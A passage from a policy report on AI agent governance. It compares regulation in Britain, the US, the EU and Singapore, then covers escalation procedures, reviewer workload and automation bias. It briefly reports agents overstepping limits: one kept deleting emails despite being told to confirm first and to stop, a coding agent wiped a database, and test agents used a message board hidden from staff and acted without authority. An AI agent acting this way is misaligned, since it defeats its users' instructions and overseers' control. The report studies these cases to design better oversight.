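American regulators responded to the Flash Crash by requiring each broker to check its own orders and by setting price limits for the whole market. Like the broker checks, most of the law that now applies to AI agents deals with organisations individually. It sets out what each one owes its customers, patients or job applicants, and covers little of what happens between organisations.

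This section compares the texts by whether they are binding, cover AI agents, require a documented route from an agent to a human, and address dealings between agents. Requiring a documented route goes further than making a human responsible. For example, a law can hold a manager responsible for a wrong insurance payment without requiring anyone to write down when the payment agent must stop and ask a human.

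### British finance

The FCA applies existing rules to AI agents and has not written a separate rulebook for them. It states on its page about AI, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the FCA published on 24 November, sets out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

Most of the relevant requirements come from two existing frameworks. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The senior managers regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Albu reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when an outside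 supplier built the AI.

Both frameworks are binding and cover agents without naming them, but neither specifies when an agent must refer a case to a person. British data protection law comes closer, because it entitles people to contest significant decisions that a firm makes about them entirely by automated means, and to have a human intervene. But the customer has to start this process, so it would not have helped with the roof claim, where the owner received money the insurer did not owe and had no reason to complain.

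The November document covers dealings between agents in more detail. According to Albu, firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liability would follow. The FCA lets each firm decide, so one insurer might require proof of an agent's authority while another accepts whatever the agent enters in the claims form.

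Regulators are quickly issuing more guidance. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), from Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators also set out what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

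### What the Mills Review would change

Mills (2026) concluded in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, the full report of the Mills Review, that the senior managers regime works well at L1 to L3, where people still make the decisions, but expects strain at L4 and L5. For example, a manager might approve an agent in January, find that the vendor has changed its model by June, and then have to show that the January checks were reasonable steps. Many firms would struggle to show this, since only 24% of respondents to the Bank of England and FCA survey had deep knowledge of the systems they had bought.

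None of the firms that responded to the review wanted to change the accountability model. They asked for guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. This guidance would also protect their managers if something went wrong.

The review found a larger gap in payments. British payment rules and open banking (the system that lets customers share bank data with other companies) assume that a person approves a transaction when it happens. An agent may act weeks after its user instructed it, and across several firms. A bank would then need to check that the agent's authority still exists and covers the payment, but Britain has no standard way for a customer to grant such authority across financial services.

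The Mills Review recommends minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. Each agent would have to be linked to an identified person and have a mandate that firms can verify, with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke it. The review describes the two most practical routes as a protocol that firms would have to follow, or standards developed through the FCA's work on open finance, which would extend data sharing beyond bank accounts. It recommends the open finance route but says that open finance may develop more slowly than the agents.

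Uncertain liability already has a practical effect. Mills points out that a firm will probably ask the customer to confirm every step if it cannot tell who would be liable for another company's faulty agent. These human checks exist only to protect the firm, and the customer may end up approving dozens of trivial steps without reading them.

The review also recommends supervision that compares data across firms, and a joint plan for incidents that affect several firms, with agreed roles and escalation criteria. Its recommendations are not binding. The FCA's board and executive decide which to adopt, and some of the proposed powers would need the government to act.

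### American finance

The United States has no single equivalent of the FCA. A binding rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, requires firms to keep and enforce written procedures for supervising their business. The rule applies whatever technology a firm uses, so a broker that deploys an agent needs procedures that cover the agent's work. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA named agents acting without human approval as a risk and suggested that firms consider where to involve people and how to track what agents do.

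Banks have less guidance on AI agents. In April 2026, the federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of statistical and other models with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks must still manage the risks of their agents under general safety rules, but the exclusion weakens the argument that existing guidance already covers agents.

### Healthcare: a human for refusals

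American health law has some of the clearest requirements for human review, and most of them apply to denials of coverage. Before a Medicare Advantage plan denies coverage based on medical necessity, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the decision. In February 2024, CMS told the plans that an algorithm may assist with a coverage decision, but the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances.

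Several states have similar laws for the insurers they regulate. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed physicians or other qualified professionals to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Since September 2025, Texas has banned the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Federal law generally prevents states from applying these insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves. Those employers' plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

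These laws restrict who may make a decision, so they would apply equally to a language model, an older scoring program or an untrained clerk. They can therefore cover AI agents without defining them, and none uses that term as its central test.

The rules are weaker when software on both sides contributes to a refusal. The law requires a person to review the refusal, but does not require that this person have access to the records behind the original request. If a hospital's AI leaves a failed treatment out of a request, the physician who reviews the insurer's refusal will not see it either, and will confirm the mistake unless they ask the hospital for the full record.

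Since 2016, federal law has excluded some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that treats patients without such a review would not meet that condition, so it may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah's agreements with Doctronic and other companies can relax state rules but cannot waive federal ones.

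### Hiring: audits, notices and appeals

American discrimination law applies to employers whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. Under federal guidelines from 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, an employer should first check the results of the whole selection process, then examine the separate stages if those results disadvantage a group. An employer that did this would find the problem in the earlier example, where three agents each had a ratio of 0.9 but the chain had a ratio of 0.729.

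New York City's newer law on automated hiring tools could miss this combined effect. Employers that use such a tool to replace or substantially assist a person's judgement must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. Each audit covers only one tool, so all three agents could have published audits with a ratio of 0.9. The general rule, which is almost 50 years old, deals with interactions better in this case.

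Federal enforcement has weakened, however. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects. Applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let applicants pursue a claim that a software vendor had acted as the legal agent, or representative, of the employers that used its screening tools. If that argument succeeds, an employer and its vendor could both be liable for the same rejection.

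State requirements differ and are still changing:

- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions, and bans uses that have a discriminatory effect.
- California's civil rights rules have required employers since October 2025 to keep records from automated decision systems for four years.
- California's privacy rules will require businesses from January 2027 to let people opt out of some automated decisions, including on hiring. In many cases, a business may instead offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.
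- Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a narrower one, which applies from January 2027.

A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order itself cannot repeal them. None of the rules in these three states governs how an applicant's agent and an employer's agent deal with each other. An applicant who appeals might therefore reach a human recruiter who never learns that one AI system produced the application and another scored it.

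### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems partly by use. Its "high-risk" list includes recruitment, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. AI in many medical devices is also high-risk. The Act does not mention AI agents, but its definition of an AI system includes software with varying levels of autonomy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that firms were uncertain how the Act would apply to agentic AI in finance.

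Because the list is specific, similar agents can face very different duties. An agent that prices health insurance is high-risk, but the insurer's three claims agents are probably not, because home insurance claims are not on the list.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer in Paris that uses AI to screen applicants therefore does not yet have to meet them, but it must already comply with data protection and discrimination law.

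Once the duties apply, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and must describe these measures in the instructions. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. The Act does not specify when an agent must stop and refer a case to a person.

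The Act has two provisions on interactions. A developer's technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with other software, "including with other AI systems". High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Of the laws discussed here, these provisions come closest to binding rules on interactions, but they apply to each system's developer and do not require two companies whose agents interact on the open internet to agree on anything.

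Another part of the Act requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This requirement protects "natural persons", so it does not require one agent to identify itself to another.

### Guidance for infrastructure and other sectors

The most detailed official advice on interactions comes from cybersecurity agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the joint work of six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. One of the six, CISA (2026), an American agency that helps protect infrastructure, announced it on 1 May.

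The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out paying insurance claims, renewing prescriptions and changing live power systems. Yet they also recommend controls for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. Judging by their conclusion, the agencies seem to mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and expand only as they gain evidence.

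The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human by default. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A request to delete logs should wait until a person reviews it, which would make it harder for a faulty or compromised agent to remove evidence of what it did.

The guidance also says each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and prove it when calling another agent. A single audit log should cover every exchange between agents, and delegated authority should expire and leave a record of who granted it. In one example, similar to the roof claim, several agents handle a payment, the result is wrong, and fragmented logs make it hard to find the step that caused the error.

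Most of this advice assumes that one organisation controls the whole system. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of trusted agents and refusing access to any agent not on it. The insurer could do this for its three claims agents, but it would have to turn away nearly every customer's agent. The agencies also suggest having agents check each other's outputs, which helps much less if the agents run on the same model and share its faults.

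In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators of equipment such as pumps, turbines and power lines to keep people responsible for safety, to plan for the AI's failure, and not to rely on language models for safety decisions. American grid operators must follow security standards on incident response and access to critical systems. Those standards apply to an agent with access to a control system, but they were not written for agents that negotiate or delegate.

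Singapore has a framework for AI agents in every sector. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it on 22 January, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) had reached version 1.5 by May. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps: limiting what agents can do, keeping humans accountable at critical points, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

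Users should also have a human contact they can escalate problems to, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The January version recommends testing agents together as well as separately, which could have caught the mistaken date in the roof claim. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

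In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. In a related project, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. It has also proposed security controls for systems with several agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, though regulators and customers can make them a condition of approval or purchase.

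| Text | Binding? | Covers agents? | Documented route to a human? | Dealings between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty and senior managers regime | Yes | Yes, without naming them | No | No |
| FCA's November 2026 expectations | Only through existing rules | By name | Help for customers | Asks firms to prepare for customers' agents |
| FINRA's supervision rule | Yes | Yes, without naming them | Written supervision procedures | No |
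| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes | Yes, without naming them | A clinician reviews refusals | No |
| California's privacy rules | From January 2027 | If they replace human judgement | Opt-out or human appeal | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | If the use is high-risk | Trained people oversee the system | Developers document links to other AI systems |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | By name | Yes | Yes, mainly within one organisation |
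| Singapore's framework | No | By name | Yes | Recommends joint testing |
| NIST's initiative | No | By name | Not its main subject | Identity and shared protocols |

### The case for relying on existing law

Many regulators and firms argue that duties that apply to any technology already cover agents. The four British regulators agree that agents fall within existing regimes, according to Financial Institutions News. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, warned against adding regulation or guidance prematurely. TheCityUK, another industry body, says in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that its members asked for clarity on how existing frameworks apply.

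These industry groups have an interest in lighter regulation, but their argument does not depend on their motives. A customer's loss is the same whether an agent, a spreadsheet or an employee caused it. A law about agents would also have to define "agent", and Mills found that companies use the word for old rules-based software. A firm could avoid a badly drafted law by renaming its product, but the Consumer Duty would still apply.

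General law can sometimes cover decisions that involve a chain of firms too. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for lenders and argued that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Without this ruling, neither company would have had to provide the protections for automated decisions.

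### The case for rules that cover several firms

The opposing argument is that a firm's duty covers only what it can reasonably foresee or control. If harm arises from a combination that neither of two firms can see, both may have met their duties while the harm continues. Burges Salmon reports that Breeden raised unresolved problems in the speech that questioned whether existing frameworks were enough, including how customers give agents consent and who is liable for a mistaken transaction.

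The Mills review partly supports both sides. It found the British framework "fit for purpose", but also that examining firms one at a time misses some risks. It expects some frameworks to need adapting as systems move beyond L4.

### Two compliant agents and a growing debt

Suppose a British customer has £500 in a current account. A savings app's agent moves anything above £500 into a savings account every morning. The bank's agent lends the customer enough to bring the balance up to £800 whenever it is lower at night, so that there is enough money for bills.

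On the first night, the bank's agent lends £300. The next morning, the app's agent moves £300 into savings, which leaves the balance too low again, so the bank's agent lends another £300. After ten days, the customer owes £3,000 and has an extra £3,000 in savings. If the debt costs 36% a year and the savings earn 4%, the customer loses about £80 a month while both balances remain.

The agents never exchange messages. Each acts within limits the customer accepted, and each firm tested its agent and can produce a full log of authorised transactions.

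Existing law would help this customer. The Consumer Duty applies to both firms, and the bank must also check that a borrower can afford a loan. The bank ought to notice ten loans in ten days, with the money from each leaving the account the next morning. The customer could complain to either firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. A new law that merely made firms responsible for harm from their agents would add little.

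It is less clear that existing law would prevent the loss or reveal it quickly. The savings app's data would show a customer saving more than ever, and the bank's would show no missed bills, so both firms could report good outcomes. The app's agent might detect a £300 deposit without classifying it as a loan, and neither firm has a general duty to tell the other how its agent works. Once somebody notices, either firm can end the cycle by stopping its agent, but the firms may still disagree about who should pay.

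Whether the firms were compliant depends on what "foreseeable" means. The first time this happens, a firm might reasonably argue that it could not have predicted the other agent's rule. If the FCA then published the case as an example of poor practice, that defence would be much weaker. The regulator could therefore close part of the gap with guidance under the Consumer Duty, without a new law. But someone would first have to compare the two firms' records to find the problem, as Mills's proposed system of supervision would allow.

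### When no firm has broken a duty

Existing duties protect people less when the harm comes from a market rather than from how a firm treats its own customers. If two roofers' agents separately learn to keep prices high, homeowners pay more, but the roofers may have broken no law. Under competition law in Britain, the EU and the United States, similar prices are generally not illegal without some form of agreement or coordination. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share, but it would not cover separate agents that reach the same result independently.

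The same difficulty arises with the rapid deposit movements that worry the Bank of England. Each customer's agent may be right to move the money, and each bank may have treated its customers fairly.

Even for harms between agents, the remedy does not have to be a law about AI. It matters more whether a rule covers the whole market. Britain's competition regulator can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that any company broke the law, though an investigation usually takes more than a year. The price limits introduced after the Flash Crash apply to trades by both people and programs. Someone can therefore argue that AI needs no special rules and still accept that some rules should apply to several firms at once.

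## What an escalation procedure needs to contain

Most of the laws that apply to AI agents leave organisations to decide when an agent must stop and refer a case to a person. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) applies operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems with limited resources, to this decision. It calls escalation "itself a control policy", meaning a rule that ties a measurable signal to a trigger level, an action and a person with authority. An instruction to "ask a human when appropriate" specifies none of these. For the insurer's payment agent, the rule might be to hold any payment of $5,000 or more and refer it to the claims manager.

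### The parts of the procedure

| Part | Example for the payment agent | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The payment exceeds $5,000, or the damage occurred within 14 days of the policy's start | The agent carries on with a case that needs a person |
| Recipient | The claims manager on duty, with a named deputy | The case sits in a shared inbox that nobody owns |
| Information | The invoice, the policy dates and the reason for stopping | The reviewer has no means of spotting the mistake |
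| Deadline | Four working hours | The answer comes too late to matter |
| Default if nobody answers | The payment stays on hold and the case goes to the deputy | Silence counts as approval |
| Authority to stop and restart | The claims manager can stop the agent; the head of claims restarts it | Reviewers can refuse one payment but not halt a faulty agent |
| Testing | Known errors planted in the queue every week | The procedure stops working and nobody notices |

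*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for escalation on any one of three triggers: the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. Ordinary software can check the last two. The first is less dependable if the agent makes the estimate, because language models often misstate their confidence, as Reid and colleagues point out. In the roof claim, the agents might have been very confident in the wrong date, 9 July. The 14-day trigger in the table would still have stopped the payment, because the policy began on 1 July.

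Each escalation has to go to a particular person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that without a named owner, an escalation cannot end in a decision that anyone is accountable for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers should have the expertise to judge the output and should not benefit from approving it. The second requirement would rule out a claims manager whose bonus depends on fast settlements.

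According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the reviewer also needs to see what is at stake, the evidence, the options, and why the software could not decide. It recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Many approval screens show far less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. In 80, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

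The deadline for review depends on how long the action can be delayed or undone. If a bank can recall a transfer for only an hour, a review four hours later cannot get the money back. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance into agents' software, requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can review it in time. That suits payments, but refusal can cause harm. A patient may run out of heart medicine while a renewal request waits, and a data centre needs cooling in the meantime. In those cases the default should be a safe substitute, such as an urgent call to a pharmacist or a fixed cooling setting.

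The pause has to be built into the software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting emails anyway and did not stop when told to. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the surrounding system suspends the agent and lets it continue only when the chosen authority responds.

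Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its tools, reverse its pending actions and switch to manual work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says a stopped agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. That record should include the cause of the stop. OpenAI's staff restarted their tests in July without knowing about the agents' message board.

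Reid and colleagues suggest testing the procedure by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Approval rates cannot measure this, because a careful reviewer and a careless one may both approve 95% of cases. Comparing the catch rate under a normal workload with the rate when reviewers have plenty of time shows how much the workload affects their ability to catch errors.

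### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent's decision has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong decision loses L. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs r and catches a share c of the errors, so it prevents an expected loss of p × L × c. The organisation should therefore escalate when:

p × L × c > r

If an error costs $2,000, a review costs $5 and reviewers catch half of all errors, the insurer should escalate any claim with a chance of error above 5 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5), or 0.5%.

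| Loss from an error | Threshold if reviewers catch half | Threshold if reviewers catch a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5% | 12.5% |
| $2,000 | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| $20,000 | 0.05% | 0.125% |

Less effective reviewers should receive fewer cases, because each of their reviews prevents less harm. If reviewers catch almost nothing, escalation wastes money and gives false reassurance, so the organisation needs better reviews or a different safeguard.

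Estimating p is the difficult part. An insurer that checked 200 similar claims would expect to find only one error if the true rate were 0.5%, so it could hardly tell a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.8%. It would need to check thousands of claims, and repeat the check whenever the model changed.

The catch rate can also change with the threshold. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates business agents together with their reviewers, warns that a more selective rule may send reviewers harder cases, which they resolve less often. An insurer that measured the catch rate on a random sample of claims could therefore overestimate the rate for escalated claims.

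The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do when they reject correct decisions, which the organisation should count as part of r. It also works badly for losses that are hard to price, such as a patient's death. A fixed trigger is safer than a calculation for such losses, and the law sometimes sets one, as it does when Medicare Advantage plans refuse care.

### How many cases reviewers can handle

Suppose a large insurer's agents handle 20,000 cases a day and escalate 5% of them. At six minutes each, the 1,000 escalated cases take 100 hours to review, which is the full working time of 12.5 people on eight-hour days. (The $5 in the example above is six minutes at $50 an hour.)

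Thirteen reviewers may not be enough, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. *SARC* models this with a standard queueing formula for cases that arrive at random and go to the next free reviewer. For this example, the formula gives the following long-run averages.

| Reviewers | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 78% | 27 seconds |
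| 15 | 83% | 1 minute |
| 14 | 89% | 2.4 minutes |
| 13 | 96% | 10 minutes |
| 12 | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

If one of 14 reviewers calls in sick, the average wait more than quadruples. Waits are much longer when cases must go to one specialist. If that specialist is busy 96% of the time, cases would wait an average of two and a half hours.

A burst of escalations can create a backlog that lasts for days. Suppose a storm leads the agents to escalate 500 extra cases at once. Fourteen reviewers can handle 140 cases an hour, but 125 new ones arrive every hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 15 an hour and takes about 33 working hours, or more than four working days, to clear. A case that joins the queue just after the burst waits about three and a half hours. With 16 reviewers, the backlog would clear in about 14 hours.

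The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. Bursts are likely, though, because copies of an agent tend to get stuck on the same problem at the same time. Grouping cases by cause can help. If 300 claims stop because a weather database is offline, one person can make one decision about all of them.

*SARC* gives an organisation four options when the expected wait is too long: add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, block that type of action, or refuse cases that nobody reviews in time. It rules out automatic approval, which would remove the safeguard when the system was busiest.

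Some companies escalate less when they are short of staff. OpenTable can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents in this way, according to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026). In the paper's mathematical model, several agents share one person's attention. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search again or ask the person, and the best choice depends partly on what the other agents need.

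The decision rule partly supports this approach. Six minutes of a reviewer's time costs $5 in wages, but the total cost is higher when other cases are waiting, because the review delays them. If that cost rises to $15, the threshold in the main example rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. But the company saves the wages while customers bear many of the additional errors. The procedure should therefore list in advance the cases that go to a person however long the queue is.

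Escalating every action to a human reviewer may be less safe than escalating only most of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated human review of 125 actions proposed by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all the actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software escalated only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

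Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows only that over-escalation can backfire. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another model of escalation, assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and suggests fatigue as a subject for future research. An organisation can measure fatigue among its own reviewers by planting errors early and late in a shift and comparing how many they catch. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds the cap.

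### Whether human review catches errors

KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations required people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. However, experiments in medicine, hiring and lending have found that people often accept an AI system's mistakes, a tendency called automation bias.

Training does not remove the tendency to follow incorrect AI suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse.

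The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that gives a rough idea of how many errors reviewers catch. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of the images correctly, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. Without wrong suggestions, both groups were right about 80% of the time. In the decision rule, c would be about 0.46 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and reviewers might be less alert if errors were rarer.

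In a hiring study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview in 1,526 simulated scenarios, with four minutes in each to pick three of five candidates. They chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or an AI that favoured neither group. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Because the candidates were similarly qualified, an individual choice could look reasonable, and the bias appeared only across many choices.

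People can also ignore good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each picked one person from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, either alone, with an AI designed to be fair, or with one that favoured men and Germans. They followed both systems about equally often. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The biased AI still turned a slight preference for women into discrimination against them. The AI was an older statistical model, but the result suggests that reviewers need to know when to overrule software, as well as being willing to do it. The participants asked for more guidance on this.

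Two 2026 experiments tested people supervising agents directly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily found the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, even when they had reviewed the code.

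In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action let 40% of these seven through, or 32% excluding a harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone approved.

Another group in Yan's study first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time. Some members of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is weaker than in a full randomised trial. Still, most of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead because a person had approved them, so an "ask" rule may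 protect much less than its author expects.

Other studies found that human involvement helped. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists with a fairer gender balance than the AI did alone, especially when they deliberated more. These recruiters were searching for candidates themselves, which takes more thought than approving a finished list. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervision made people less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided these designs by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, but they found supervising it mentally demanding.

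Telling reviewers how reliable an AI's recommendations are can improve their decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial did not test the two additions separately, and the traffic light would help less if all the models shared a fault.

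For the insurer, this evidence favours making silent errors visible before a person sees the case. Software could compare the date of damage with weather records and flag a mismatch. A claims manager who saw "no storm recorded on 9 July" would be much more likely to question the roof claim than one who saw only an amount and a policy number.

### What changes with several agents

The higher authority that receives an escalation can be another agent rather than a person. Suppose the payment agent returns a claim to the assessment agent because the date looks doubtful. The assessment agent asks the triage agent to confirm the date, and the triage agent reads the same invoice and sends back the same date. The claim could circulate among them for days while every agent follows its instructions. To prevent this, each case can carry a list of the agents that have handled it and go to a named person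 after, say, two transfers. The deadline should run from the first escalation so that transfers don't extend it.

Two organisations can also get stuck waiting for each other. The insurer's agent may hold a payment until the builder confirms that the repair is finished, while the builder's agent withholds confirmation until the money arrives. If each side's default is to do nothing, the roof stays half-repaired even though both procedures are working as written. Dai and colleagues argue that designers should set rules for communication and commitment that prevent such deadlocks. The two firms could agree that the insurer pays half in advance, or that after two days a named person at each firm must call the other.

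Even when a case reaches the right person, the reasoning behind it may be spread across several agents' records. Reid and colleagues suggest that each handoff include a readable summary of the task, its purpose, the sender and the recipient. They also suggest testing reviewers by asking them to reconstruct completed cases and identify where someone could have intervened.

Some harms never trigger an escalation because each case looks normal. Suppose an insurer usually refuses 10% of its roof claims and receives 400 in a week. It should expect about 40 refusals, and chance would rarely produce more than 58. If its AI agents refuse 65, something has probably changed, even if every refusal seems reasonable on its own. Factories have long used control charts to spot such changes, and Dai and colleagues propose them for AI agents. An alarm from the chart should go to someone who can change or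 stop the whole system, because a person reviewing individual claims would see nothing wrong.

Small changes take longer to detect. If the refusal rate rose to 13%, the insurer would expect 52 refusals in a week, below the weekly limit of 58. Over four weeks it would expect 208, above the four-week limit of 196. By then, about 48 more people than usual would have had a claim refused, so the procedure also needs a way to reopen past decisions.

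Dai and colleagues describe a graded response for supply chains, where individually sensible orders can add up to large swings in stock. If orders vary much more than customer demand, the agents switch to a simple, conservative stocking rule. If the problem persists, a person must authorise further action.

### Human approval and automatic limits

Human approval works only if the action can be delayed until someone reviews it. An agent that makes one payment a second would make 360 payments during a six-minute review. Preventing harm at that speed, or at the speed of the coding agent that wiped a database in nine seconds, requires a limit that software enforces.

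The limit also has to cover total payments over a period. With only a cap of $5,000 per payment, a faulty agent could still send $1.8 million in six minutes. An additional cap of $50,000 an hour would limit the first hour's loss to that amount, however tired or busy the reviewers were. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules, which also didn't depend on reviewers, blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, while people who received a prompt blocked only 66 of 199.

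Automatic limits also have drawbacks, which may be why Yan's participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride they needed as well as the lounge pass they had not asked for. A limit also covers only what its designers anticipated. The $5,000 cap would not have stopped the roof payment, which was for an ordinary amount but on the wrong date.

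Fast systems therefore need a limit that takes effect immediately, like the trading pause in the Flash Crash, and a person who decides what happens next. For the insurer, the hourly cap could stop all payments and alert the head of claims, who could raise the cap after a real storm. That decision needs the same care as any other escalation, because a storm and a faulty agent would trip the cap in the same way.

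## What rules for interactions between agents need to contain

The insurer can cap its payment agent's spending and name the person who may raise the cap. It has no such control over a builder's agent, and the cap does not determine whose instructions the payment agent should follow. Both problems require rules for interactions between agents. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat these rules as a separate layer of governance, because rules for an AI model cannot cover everything that happens once many agents built on it interact.

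### Ten elements

Each element in the table answers a failure that has either happened or follows from a worked example.

| Element | What the rule has to settle | Failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and principal | Which agent is this, and whom does it act for? | Three agents share a login, so nobody can tell which one approved a payment |
| Mandate | What did the principal authorise, up to what limit and until when? | One of OpenAI's test agents told another to "GO" without any authority |
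| Limits on delegation | How much authority can an agent pass on? | Copies of an agent multiply its spending limit |
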